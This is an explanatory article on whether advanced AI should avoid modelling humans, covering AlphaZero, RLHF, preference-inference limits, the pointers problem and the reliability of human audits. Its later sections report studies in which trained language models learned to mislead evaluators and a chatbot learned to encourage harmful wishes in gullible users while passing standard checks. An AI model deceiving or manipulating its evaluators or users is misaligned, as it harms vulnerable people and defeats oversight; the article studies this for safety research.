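# AI safety without human models: the case for and against

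## What does it mean for an AI system to avoid modelling humans?

Most methods for making advanced AI safe have the system learn what people want, what they approve of, or how they behave. Fewer researchers study whether some powerful systems could do without that knowledge, and whether they would be safer without it. Systems range from those that model humans very little, such as a program that taught itself a board game, to those that model them extensively, such as an assistant that learned from human text and ratings.

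In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program for the game of Go, without showing it any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it started from random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. At each position a neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search looked ahead from those suggestions. The training procedure then adjusted the network towards the search's choices and the game's final result. The program beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi with a program called AlphaZero, which started with only the rules. Its training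 minimises this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's forecast of the result, z is the actual result, p is the network's probability for each move, and π is the search's probability for each move. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. The rules of the game determine z and the search produces π, so no part of the formula depends on a person's opinion.

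People contribute to every stage of an assistant's training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes an early case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers began with GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked answers that the models produced. The researchers trained another network, the reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. Finally, they tuned the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

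### Human models and what they stand in for

The term "human model" comes from *Thoughts on Human Models*, published in 2019 by Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. They define a human model as anything a system has learned from expressions of human values, such as statements, choices and approval, or from the processes behind them. Their definition also includes models that imitate other parts of human thought or behaviour without aiming to capture preferences. InstructGPT's reward model fits the first part of the definition, and GPT-3 fits the second because it imitates human writing.

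Kumar and Garrabrant separate people's actual preferences, meaning what they would want on reflection, from procedures for evaluating those preferences, such as a rating, a vote or "this looks good to me". Human models belong with the evaluation procedures. Their example is a highly accurate model of whether people would say yes or no to a description of an outcome. Even a perfect model of this kind could miss what people want, because people answer with limited time and information. Ouyang and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their procedure for InstructGPT fits the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values.

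The gap matters because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone optimises it hard. Kumar and Garrabrant illustrate this with exams. A student's score reflects knowledge of the material if they studied the material, but skill at passing the exam if they studied past papers. The higher a student pushes their score by studying past papers, the less it reflects their knowledge of the material.

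### Where the usual methods put a human model

Learning from human feedback is the method behind InstructGPT's last two stages. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed it on video games and simulated robots. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A network assigns a predicted reward to every moment of a clip. If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for the two clips, the method assumes that

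P(person prefers A to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

so a lead of 1 in predicted reward gives clip A about a 73% chance. The method fits the network to the person's recorded choices while the robot learns to collect as much predicted reward as it can. In AlphaZero's formula the target is the result of a game; here it is a person's verdict. The human model is the reward network, which Christiano and colleagues themselves describe as a "preference-predictor".

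Value learning means inferring what people want from evidence such as their behaviour and having the system act on the result. One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, takes demonstrations of a task and works out a reward function that would explain them. The human model is the assumed link between what people do and what they want.

Assistance games, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, have two players, a person and an AI system. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who proposed the framework with three colleagues in 2016, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the players share a goal but only the person knows what it is. The system has to learn the goal from their interactions, so it needs a model of how a person with a given goal would act. Learning from human feedback is a special case in which the person can only state a preference.

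The researcher Paul Christiano developed the iterated amplification proposal in 2016 and 2017. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) summarises it as repeatedly training AI systems to learn from human experts who have AI helpers. A person breaks a hard question into parts, gives the parts to copies of the current system and assembles an answer. The next version learns to produce such answers directly, and the person then works with that version on harder questions. The trained system in effect predicts what a person with AI assistance would answer.

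Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, so it favours a debater that can predict the judge.

Kumar and Garrabrant point out that some technical results from these methods might still hold if an independent algorithm supplied the feedback instead of a person. Christiano and colleagues had already run their method this way as a comparison, using a program that picked whichever clip scored higher on the task's built-in reward. In the robot tasks, that reward depended on distances, positions and velocities, so the same algorithm learned about moving bodies and nothing about human raters.

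### Three meanings of "without human models"

The phrase "avoid modelling humans" can describe what goes into a system's training or what the system knows afterwards. Developers may use no human data (text, recordings or demonstrations by people). They may use no human feedback (ratings or comparisons). Or the finished system may have no knowledge of people, however it was trained. The table distinguishes these three senses, and its last two systems are hypothetical.

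| System | Human data | Human feedback | Knowledge of people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | No | No | Almost none |
| Network that imitates expert Go players | Yes | No | Yes, of how experts play |
| Simulated robot that learned a backflip | No | Yes | Yes, in the reward network |
| InstructGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bus planner trained in a simulated city | No | No | Yes, of how passengers travel |
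| Equation solver trained on textbook problems, with a person marking the answers | Yes | Yes | Very little |

Silver and colleagues actually built the Go imitator, using the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero and training it to predict expert moves. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse. AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, beat it after less than 24 hours of training.

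The robot learned its backflip from about an hour of human comparisons, with no demonstration. After training, its developers could discard the reward network and keep only the part that moves the joints, which would contain little information about humans beyond one rater's preferences about backflips. The entry in the last column therefore depends on which parts one counts as the finished system.

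The bus planner can learn about people from its task. Suppose its developers write a simulator in which passengers choose between routes, and let the planner learn by trial and error. Even though nobody gives it text or ratings, it must learn when passengers travel and how long they will wait in order to do well. Kumar and Garrabrant give a similar example, the design of a city's transit system, and add that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them. When a system picks up such information from tasks, data or surroundings without being trained to model people, it has an implicit human model. The equation solver would have a slight one, since textbook problems reflect what their authors found worth asking.

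Kumar and Garrabrant worry about the finished system containing a model of humans. Human data and human feedback matter because a system can learn such a model from them, but excluding both would not be enough if the task itself is about people.

### A matter of degree

Under a strict reading, even AlphaGo Zero contains some information about people. Its developers checked how often it chose the same move as a professional, and it sometimes did, because strong players will agree on some moves however they learned the game. AlphaZero likewise found the most common human chess openings without being shown any.

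Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thinks this is the normal case. In the conversation with Garrabrant that Bensinger published, he proposed a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models people. He argued mainly that a system's place on the scale depends mostly on the task its developers set, and much less on where the feedback comes from. On this view, iterated amplification could produce a very capable physics system that knows little about humans, while a system for sales or marketing would learn about them however it was trained. Go gives his view limited support, because the game contains no people to model but is also a very narrow domain. AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

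Garrabrant got Shah to qualify the claim. Outcome feedback scores only a system's results, which for a physics problem can be nearly independent of people. Process feedback also scores the reasoning behind them. Nobody has a neat, human-independent standard for good reasoning, so the scores will carry a good deal of information about whoever gives them, and the system will learn it. Shah accepted this for physics, where he guessed that process feedback might increase the human information tenfold, though he said he had made the number up. For sales, he thought it would add about 1%.

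Both men were trying to describe mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits and H(X|Y) is what remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose a person approves half of a large pile of designs, so there is one bit of uncertainty about each verdict. If an observer who can read a network's internal state guesses the verdicts correctly nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the network carries about 0.53 bits about each verdict. Kumar and Garrabrant want such numbers to be low, partly so that a human check on the system's work stays independent.

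Mutual information is too crude a test for human models because two good chess players can share information without either having studied the other, as AlphaZero's openings show. Donald Hobson, who was in the audience for the conversation, suggested counting only the information about people that remains after accounting for physics and other background facts. Garrabrant replied that he had never intended mutual information to be the actual criterion, and that the right concept may not exist yet.

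In practice, a developer would have to look inside a system to check whether it is modelling humans. Developers can use interpretability tools to examine a network's internal values and find out which concepts it is using. Garrabrant is generally pessimistic about these tools, but he thinks that with twenty years of real effort, developers might be able to use them to distinguish a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people.

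### What the 2019 post asks for

Kumar and Garrabrant want safety researchers to spend more effort on designs that can succeed without human models, in addition to pursuing the usual methods.

They find a lack of engineering work that avoids human models, meaning proposals that come with next steps for trying them out. Nearly all engineering work, they wrote, assumed human modelling, while the research that avoided it tended to be theory, such as MIRI's work on the foundations of agency. They suggest two ways to help. Researchers could make advanced AI less likely to develop human models by default, for instance by favouring training in computer-generated virtual worlds over training on human text and video. They could also develop safety techniques that need no human model, such as ways of containing a system or measuring its side effects, so that these are ready if someone builds a highly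 capable system that doesn't model humans.

The post lists difficulties with its own proposal and says that its arguments are "not intended to be decisive". It is firmer about timing, and says that designers should probably decide early whether to model humans, because it is important to do this very well if it is a good idea and best not to do it at all if it is a bad one. That advice treats the choice as all or nothing, which fits awkwardly with Shah's scale. A designer who accepts the scale has to decide how much knowledge of people is too much, which the post does not try to settle.

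### A short history

The concern predates Kumar and Garrabrant's post, which appeared in early 2019. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already warned of "mind crime", the mistreatment of morally relevant beings inside a computation, and a detailed enough model of a person might be such a being. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had described a "behaviourist genie", an AI that performs tasks but is kept by its designers from modelling minds in detail. By Garrabrant's account, the post began when he ranted at Kumar, who wrote it up. In May 2020 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger included "STEM AI", a system trained only on abstract science, engineering and mathematics problems, in an overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. By the time of his conversation with Shah on 28 February 2021, Garrabrant had come to think that the 2019 post left out his strongest reason, that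 people could more easily oversee a system that does not think about humans at all. The transcript came out on 4 August 2021, and MIRI's *August 2021 Newsletter* (2021) described its subject, whether to avoid human-modelling capabilities in the first AGI systems, as "one of the central questions in AI alignment strategy".

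## Why is it hard to learn what people want from what they do and say?

A system that learns people's preferences can observe only their behaviour, such as the routes they drive or the answers they give to questions. To infer preferences from behaviour, it needs an assumption about how people act on their preferences. If that assumption is wrong, the learned model can predict every choice a person makes and still be wrong about what the person wants.

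### One act, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with three mathematical objects. The policy π lists what the person does in each situation. The reward R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, for how much the person wants it. The planner p turns rewards into actions, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and bad habits. The three are linked by

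p(R) = π

The system observes π and has to work backwards to p and R.

Suppose that a woman on a diet eats a slice of cake, and that the reward for leaving it alone is 0. Each row of this table predicts that she eats the cake.

| Planner | R(cake) | Why she eats it | How to help her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational: picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 1 is more than 0 | Offer more cake |
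| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | −1 is less than 0 | Keep cake away from her |
| Indifferent: eats cake whatever the reward | 0 | The reward plays no part | Nothing helps or harms |

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build these three explanations for any behaviour. The rational one assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational one reverses the sign of that reward and has the planner minimise it. In the indifferent one, the planner contains the whole policy. Most people would offer a fourth explanation, that she likes cake, cares more about her diet, and gave in. That also fits, but her behaviour gives no reason to prefer it to the other three.

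Watching her for longer would not reveal what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows her entire policy, π, and can predict her perfectly. They prove that for every possible reward, some planner still produces π. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π works with any reward. Asking her what she wants has the same problem, because her answer is another action that the system needs a planner to interpret. She may say that she wants to keep to her diet because she does want to, or because she would like to be someone who wants to.

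Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Some are harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, doesn't change how a person ranks the options. Observing a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can resolve others. Neither point helps when the person may be irrational in unknown ways.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

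If a planner p and a reward R fit, running p on R produces the policy π, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The three strange explanations are barely longer than that program, so they are among the simplest available. The indifferent one, for example, needs only the program for π, a line that makes the planner follow it, and a reward of zero.

A second step is to define, for any planner p, a planner −p that treats each reward as if its sign were reversed, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p acting on −R gives exactly the same behaviour as p acting on R, and its description is longer by only two minus signs. Even if a system reached the right explanation of a person, it would have almost no reason, on grounds of simplicity, to prefer that explanation to one with every preference reversed.

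The explanation that people would accept is probably longer than the strange ones. It has to specify how strong each human bias is, which may vary from case to case. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to specify which acts count as mistakes. Cultures differ about this, and people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

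Armstrong and Mindermann label this last part a conjecture. The rest depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character. When the two researchers counted a program's running time as well as its length, the strange explanations remained about as simple by that measure.

Their remedy is to add what they call normative assumptions, which are claims about which rewards are likely or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply these claims, but people must share some of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants. One option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and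 think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If someone could read her reasoning and saw her calculating odds from the cards, they would conclude that she wants the money. In a computer program, the variable names would reveal this. Nobody has such labels for a brain, and even a program's labels could mislead.

Assumptions can also come from examples where the reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and discusses methods that learn the planner from such examples. For instance, researchers could watch people play games for points and learn what kinds of mistakes they make. Using this to infer what people want from their diets would then depend on them making the same kinds of mistakes when they choose food.

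Another reply is that the system should stay uncertain about the reward and act cautiously, which is part of the appeal of assistance games. Armstrong and Mindermann have some sympathy for this, because a system with a wrong model can make disastrous decisions with high confidence. But uncertainty helps most when evidence can reduce it, and here it can't until someone supplies probabilities for the different planners. They also apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, the gap between a system's results and the best it could have achieved. If every reward remains possible, no course of action is safe, because whatever the system does, some reward gives it at least half of the largest regret that any behaviour could produce.

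### What the Bradley–Terry formula assumes

Working systems avoid this impasse by assuming a planner. For comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Christiano and colleagues used to train their reward network. The assumed planner usually picks the option with the higher score, and errs less often as the gap between the scores widens. Economists call the same formula the binary logit model (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the data can determine rewards only relative to one another, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes. This limit is minor for a single person who really does choose this way, because enough comparisons would recover that person's utilities up to a constant (*Distortion of AI Alignment*, 2025).

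Real choices violate the formula in at least two ways, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). One is that preferences can be circular. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time, because a different feature stands out in each pair. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The best fit gives all three the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair even though people favor one option in each.

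The other is that raters differ. Imagine that 60% of them prefer A to B by a gap of 3, while 40% prefer B to A by a gap of 10, and that each group follows the formula exactly. About 57% of the pooled choices go to A, and the fitted reward puts A ahead by about 0.29. Yet if the two groups' units are comparable, B is better by 2.2 on average. The fit goes wrong because a rater can do no more than choose B every time, so a huge preference produces almost the same choices as a fairly strong one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that the fitted reward can act as "a hidden social welfare function", meaning that it weighs people against each other without anyone having chosen the weights. More comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the two groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the different types of rater, and that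 rankings of three or more answers are needed.

The error can even reverse the direction of a preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four possible answers, a and b in one group and c and d in the other. Raters' preferences form a circle: they mostly prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b. The first group scores higher on a measure built from the odds of the raters' true choices, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores favour the second. The numbers were carefully chosen, so the example proves that such reversals are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are.

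A flaw in the learned reward may stay hidden until a system optimises it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is some feature that earned reward in the training data without making answers acceptable, and α is how much of the reward is genuine. Take α = 0.6. An answer with q = 0.8 and s = 0 gets 0.48, while a worse answer with q = 0.5 and s = 1 gets 0.70. As long as q and s tend to rise together, r predicts good answers well. A system that searches for the highest r will find the answers where they come apart. Goodhart's law describes the same failure, and it becomes more serious when the feature is whatever pleases the raters.

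### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

A similar problem arises when a system learns from what people do instead of from comparisons. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, collected examples in a 2017 post on inverse reinforcement learning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, the system infers that they like resetting passwords.

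Steinhardt and Evans's most detailed example is a simulation of a person with nine days to write a tedious paper. Writing it lowers the person's utility by 1, and finishing raises it by R, which the system has to estimate. A fully rational person would do the work on the first day or never, since waiting slightly lowers the total. So after six days of waiting, a method that assumes near-rational choice assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that the person doesn't care about the paper. When the person then writes it on the last possible day, the method treats the whole sequence as random noise and returns to roughly its original estimate. A method that allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give the present moment too much weight, never assigns a high probability to the person not caring.

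Accurate prediction is a poor safeguard against such mistakes. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task for the sake of a goal on day 100. A system that models them as enjoying boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A system that models the goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how the task leads to the goal would take it below 99%, and training would then favour the wrong explanation. Steinhardt and Evans accept that finer details of the person's behaviour might reveal the goal, but they doubt we can rely on this.

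In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) determined exactly how wrong the assumed planner can be before the inferred reward becomes useless, for the planners in common use. The most important is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action a in situation s is proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where Q is the long-run value of the action and β measures how reliably the person picks good ones. The Bradley–Terry model is essentially Boltzmann rationality with two options.

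They found that a system using this planner will still learn which behaviour is best for the person, as long as the person takes each action at least some of the time and takes the best one most often. The procrastinating writer doesn't meet this condition, because the writer usually waits, which is the wrong choice. If the system must also rank all the worse courses of action correctly, it can tolerate only a wrong β. A planner that assumes perfect choice can't tolerate any error.

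None of the standard planners is robust to an error in the discount rate, which is how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Suppose a person counts tomorrow's rewards at half their value, and so takes something worth 1 today over something worth 1.9 tomorrow. A system that assumes they count tomorrow's rewards at 90% will infer that the second thing is worth less than 1.11. It might even infer that the second thing is worth less than the first, and give the person the less valuable one when both are available at once.

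The 2022 results require the inferred reward to match the true one exactly, but Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount rate would give a reward whose best behaviour was similar. They then replaced the exact match with a distance between rewards, which is zero when two rewards rank all behaviour in the same way. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the assumed planner can still lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This result concerns what a method can guarantee, and doesn't establish how often real people's behaviour would cause large errors.

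People also change as they learn, but most earlier work assumed that they behave in a fixed way. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a system watching someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. They first assume only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. The system can then learn what the viewer likes best by copying the latest choice, but it cannot in general learn how much the viewer likes each option, however long it watches. If the viewer settles on thrillers, for example, the system may never learn whether comedies come a close second or a distant last.

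If the viewer's behaviour instead settles into the Boltzmann pattern, the system can recover the full rewards. The viewer keeps making some poor choices, and the frequency of those choices shows how large the differences in reward are. With β = 1, choosing thrillers over comedies 73% of the time means that the reward for thrillers is higher by about 1. The system therefore learns how much people want things from their mistakes, which it can do only if it has the right theory of how they make them.

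### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Skalse and Abate think that a model of human choice will never be completely free of error, except possibly in narrow domains. Safety researchers make a related distinction between ambitious and narrow value learning. Ambitious value learning is the attempt to learn what people want in general, well enough that a powerful system could act on it across the world and over a long time. Narrow value learning is the attempt to learn only what someone wants within a particular task.

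Learning people's preferences in a narrow domain has had some success. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project that used Google Maps data to infer travellers' preferences, including how they trade off traffic against hills and scenery. The reward function had 360 million parameters and the data covered 110 million trips. Route quality improved by 16–24%, and Rawat and Rust know of no larger published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning. However, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, which their survey lists as an open problem for the field.

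Mistakes in route planning do little harm, because travellers choose their own destinations and can ignore a bad suggestion. A grocery service could likewise learn which brand of flour the dieter prefers without deciding whether she ought to eat cake. For tasks like these, the narrow approach answers much of Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, since they agree that current methods can work well on well-specified problems. It answers the objection less well for the systems Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind. Designing a city's transit network means weighing one group's long commute against another's noise, and a system that does this for people needs to know much more about what they value.

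### The pointers problem

Even a system with the right planner would still need to know what a person's preferences are about. The researcher John Wentworth raised this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about trees, friends and strangers' happiness, all of which they infer from what they see and hear. In statistical terms these are latent variables, quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. A person's values are a function of the latent variables in that person's own model of the world, and an AI system will have a different model.

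Wentworth asks the reader to imagine a system that shows people pictures from various possible worlds and has them rank the worlds. In one world, there is a genocide in a remote country. If the pictures don't show it, people will rank that world as highly as one without it. If some pictures show news reports of mass graves, people will rank that world low, and the system may learn that they want to keep mass killings out of the news. The rankings reflect what people believe about each world, but people care about what is actually happening there.

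Having people rank the system's possible actions would not solve this problem, because they would have to predict the results of each action and may lack the knowledge or even the concepts to do so. Wentworth's example is a premodern thinker trying to judge genetic engineering. Even an ideally rational person's behaviour does not reveal everything they want. They may care about the happiness of people they will never meet or affect, and none of their choices would show this.

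The hardest cases arise when a person's model of the world is wrong. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy that desire. A system that adopts the person's model will make bad predictions, but if it keeps its own, better model, that model may contain nothing that corresponds to what the person cares about. Wentworth thinks this makes the problem worse than the one Steinhardt and Evans described, because designers can improve the system's model but can't choose the person's.

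He does not think every case is hopeless. The word "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells an observer something about others, so even a very different mind would have reason to notice the pattern. Wentworth discussed a general version of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). If it holds for most of what people value, a system could match many human concepts to its own. It seems less likely to help with concepts such as fairness or dignity, where people disagree about what the pattern is.

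A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), makes explicit that the pointers problem applies to systems that are supposed to learn people's values and act on them. A system that only proves theorems avoids this problem and does not have to guess at anyone's planner. All these difficulties count against relying on a human model, but they do not show that doing without one is easier. Someone still has to tell a system without a human model what to achieve, and Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge in *Thoughts on Human Models* that explicit objectives usually leave out things people care about.

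## Can approval be trusted when the system has learned its judge?

People can inspect a system's work before they act on it, however the system learned to do it. Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* is that people learn less from an inspection when the system has a human model. Such a system has learned something about what inspectors approve of, so its work may pass because it is good or because it suits them.

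### An audit on invented cities

Their example is an AGI system that designs the mass transit network for a new city. Its developers are fairly confident that it is safe, but not certain. They run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, first on data for an invented city and then on data for stranger ones, to see how it copes with unfamiliar conditions. Each time it returns a sensible-looking network with supporting arguments and figures. The developers must decide whether to give it the real city's data and build what it proposes.

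Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the result more readily if the system had no human model. A system that knows about trains and roads, but little about what impresses planners, will mostly produce good-looking plans by producing good ones. A system that also knows what planners like to see can also get approval with a bad plan that looks good. People should expect to be fooled to the extent that such a plan is easier to produce than a good one. Training that rewards approval is enough to cause this, even without deliberate manipulation.

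The developers lose an independent audit, a check by a judge whose habits the system has not learned. In the exam analogy, the audit is the exam and the human model is the stack of past papers. The system has overfitted to approval by learning its judges' quirks along with the subject. The developers can't see this from the results because they also use human judgement to assess the plan.

Any transit planner has to learn when passengers travel, but it threatens the audit only if it also learns which flaws a planning committee tends to miss.

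Leaving out human models does not remove the problem completely. If auditors reject a flawed plan, the developers will debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws the auditors overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They consider it weaker than in-loop optimisation, where the pressure to satisfy the judge acts inside the system's training or search. A team that builds twenty versions and keeps the one its auditors like best chooses only once, while training on approval selects over thousands of outputs and adjusts the system each time. The post does not measure this difference, which would shrink if developers automated their debugging and scored hundreds of versions against the same audit.

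### What a pass is worth

Suppose a system produces 1,000 designs, of which 300 are good. The auditor passes 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones, so 270 good designs and 70 bad ones pass. About 79% of the designs that pass (270 of 340) are good. Now suppose the system has learned the auditor's habits, and 60% of its bad designs pass. The same 270 good designs pass along with 420 bad ones, so about 39% of the designs that pass (270 of 690) are good.

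Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

odds that a passed design is good = odds before the audit × (pass rate of good designs / pass rate of bad designs)

A pass multiplies the odds that a design is good by 9 in the first case and by only 1.5 in the second. But the second system looks better to the developers, because 69% of its designs pass instead of 34%. If they still believe that the auditor catches 90% of bad designs, they will calculate that about 74% of the system's designs are good, and that about 96% of those that pass are good.

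This comparison assumes that the human model improves only the system's ability to please the auditor. It may also improve the designs, since understanding people helps in designing things for them. The system then deserves as much trust as the first one if 72% of its designs are good to begin with.

| System | Good designs in 1,000 | Good designs that pass | Bad designs that pass | Chance that a passed design is good |
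| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has not learned the auditor | 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| Has learned the auditor, designs no better | 300 | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| Has learned the auditor, designs much better | 720 | 648 | 168 | 79% |

The argument therefore depends on how much the human model improves the work. The system in the last row is also more useful, because it supplies more than twice as many good designs. But its audit raises confidence only from 72% to 79%, whereas the first system's audit raises it from 30%. Developers could rely on the last system only if they knew the 72% figure from some source other than approval. They could count wins for a chess program, but they might have to build several transit networks and wait years to judge a system that designs them.

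### Convincing without being correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with human evaluators. They trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The answer was scored by a reward network trained either on ratings of such arguments or on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the second, a model wrote programs, and the reward depended on whether each program passed two simple tests.

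The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether a model had produced them before or after this training. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per answer and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
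| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. If the programming figures replace the 10% and 60% in the transit example, the chance that a passed design is good falls from 57% to 45%, a smaller loss than in the example but still substantial. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazy. For one problem, the trained model's tangled program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout let evaluators find the error easily.

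As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and people accepted their wrong answers much less often than after the original training. This suggests that the original models became misleading because their reward was imperfect.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised serious criticisms of the story results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward network never received the stories as input. When they reran one of the story experiments, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

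They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness. They did not repeat the human study. They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but one of their own checks makes this doubtful. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so some other change must also have mattered.

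Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that many companies cut text in this way to save computing power. They had hidden the stories from the reward network to imitate human judges who lack time to check a long document. The original paper did not mention this choice and presented its set-up as standard practice, so its figures are poor evidence of what ordinary training does.

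The two experiments fit Kumar and Garrabrant's condition about which kind of plan is easier to produce. A model that could not read the story was unlikely to find the right answer, so a persuasive argument was its best route to reward. Once it had the story, finding the right answer became easier. The results therefore leave most reason to worry about tasks that are too hard both for the system to do well and for people to check.

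### When the system can tell its judges apart

Training can exploit a judge's weaknesses only through information the system has about the judge. Paid raters are usually anonymous, so training on their ratings teaches a model what works on raters in general. Users reveal much more about themselves in conversation.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In a therapy setting, they made as few as 2% of the users gullible and dependent on the chatbot. These users gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged harmful wishes, such as wanting to use drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage such wishes in these users while still giving everyone else proper advice.

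An auditor who read 30 of these conversations at random would have a 55% chance of seeing no gullible user. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference from the original chatbot. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests.

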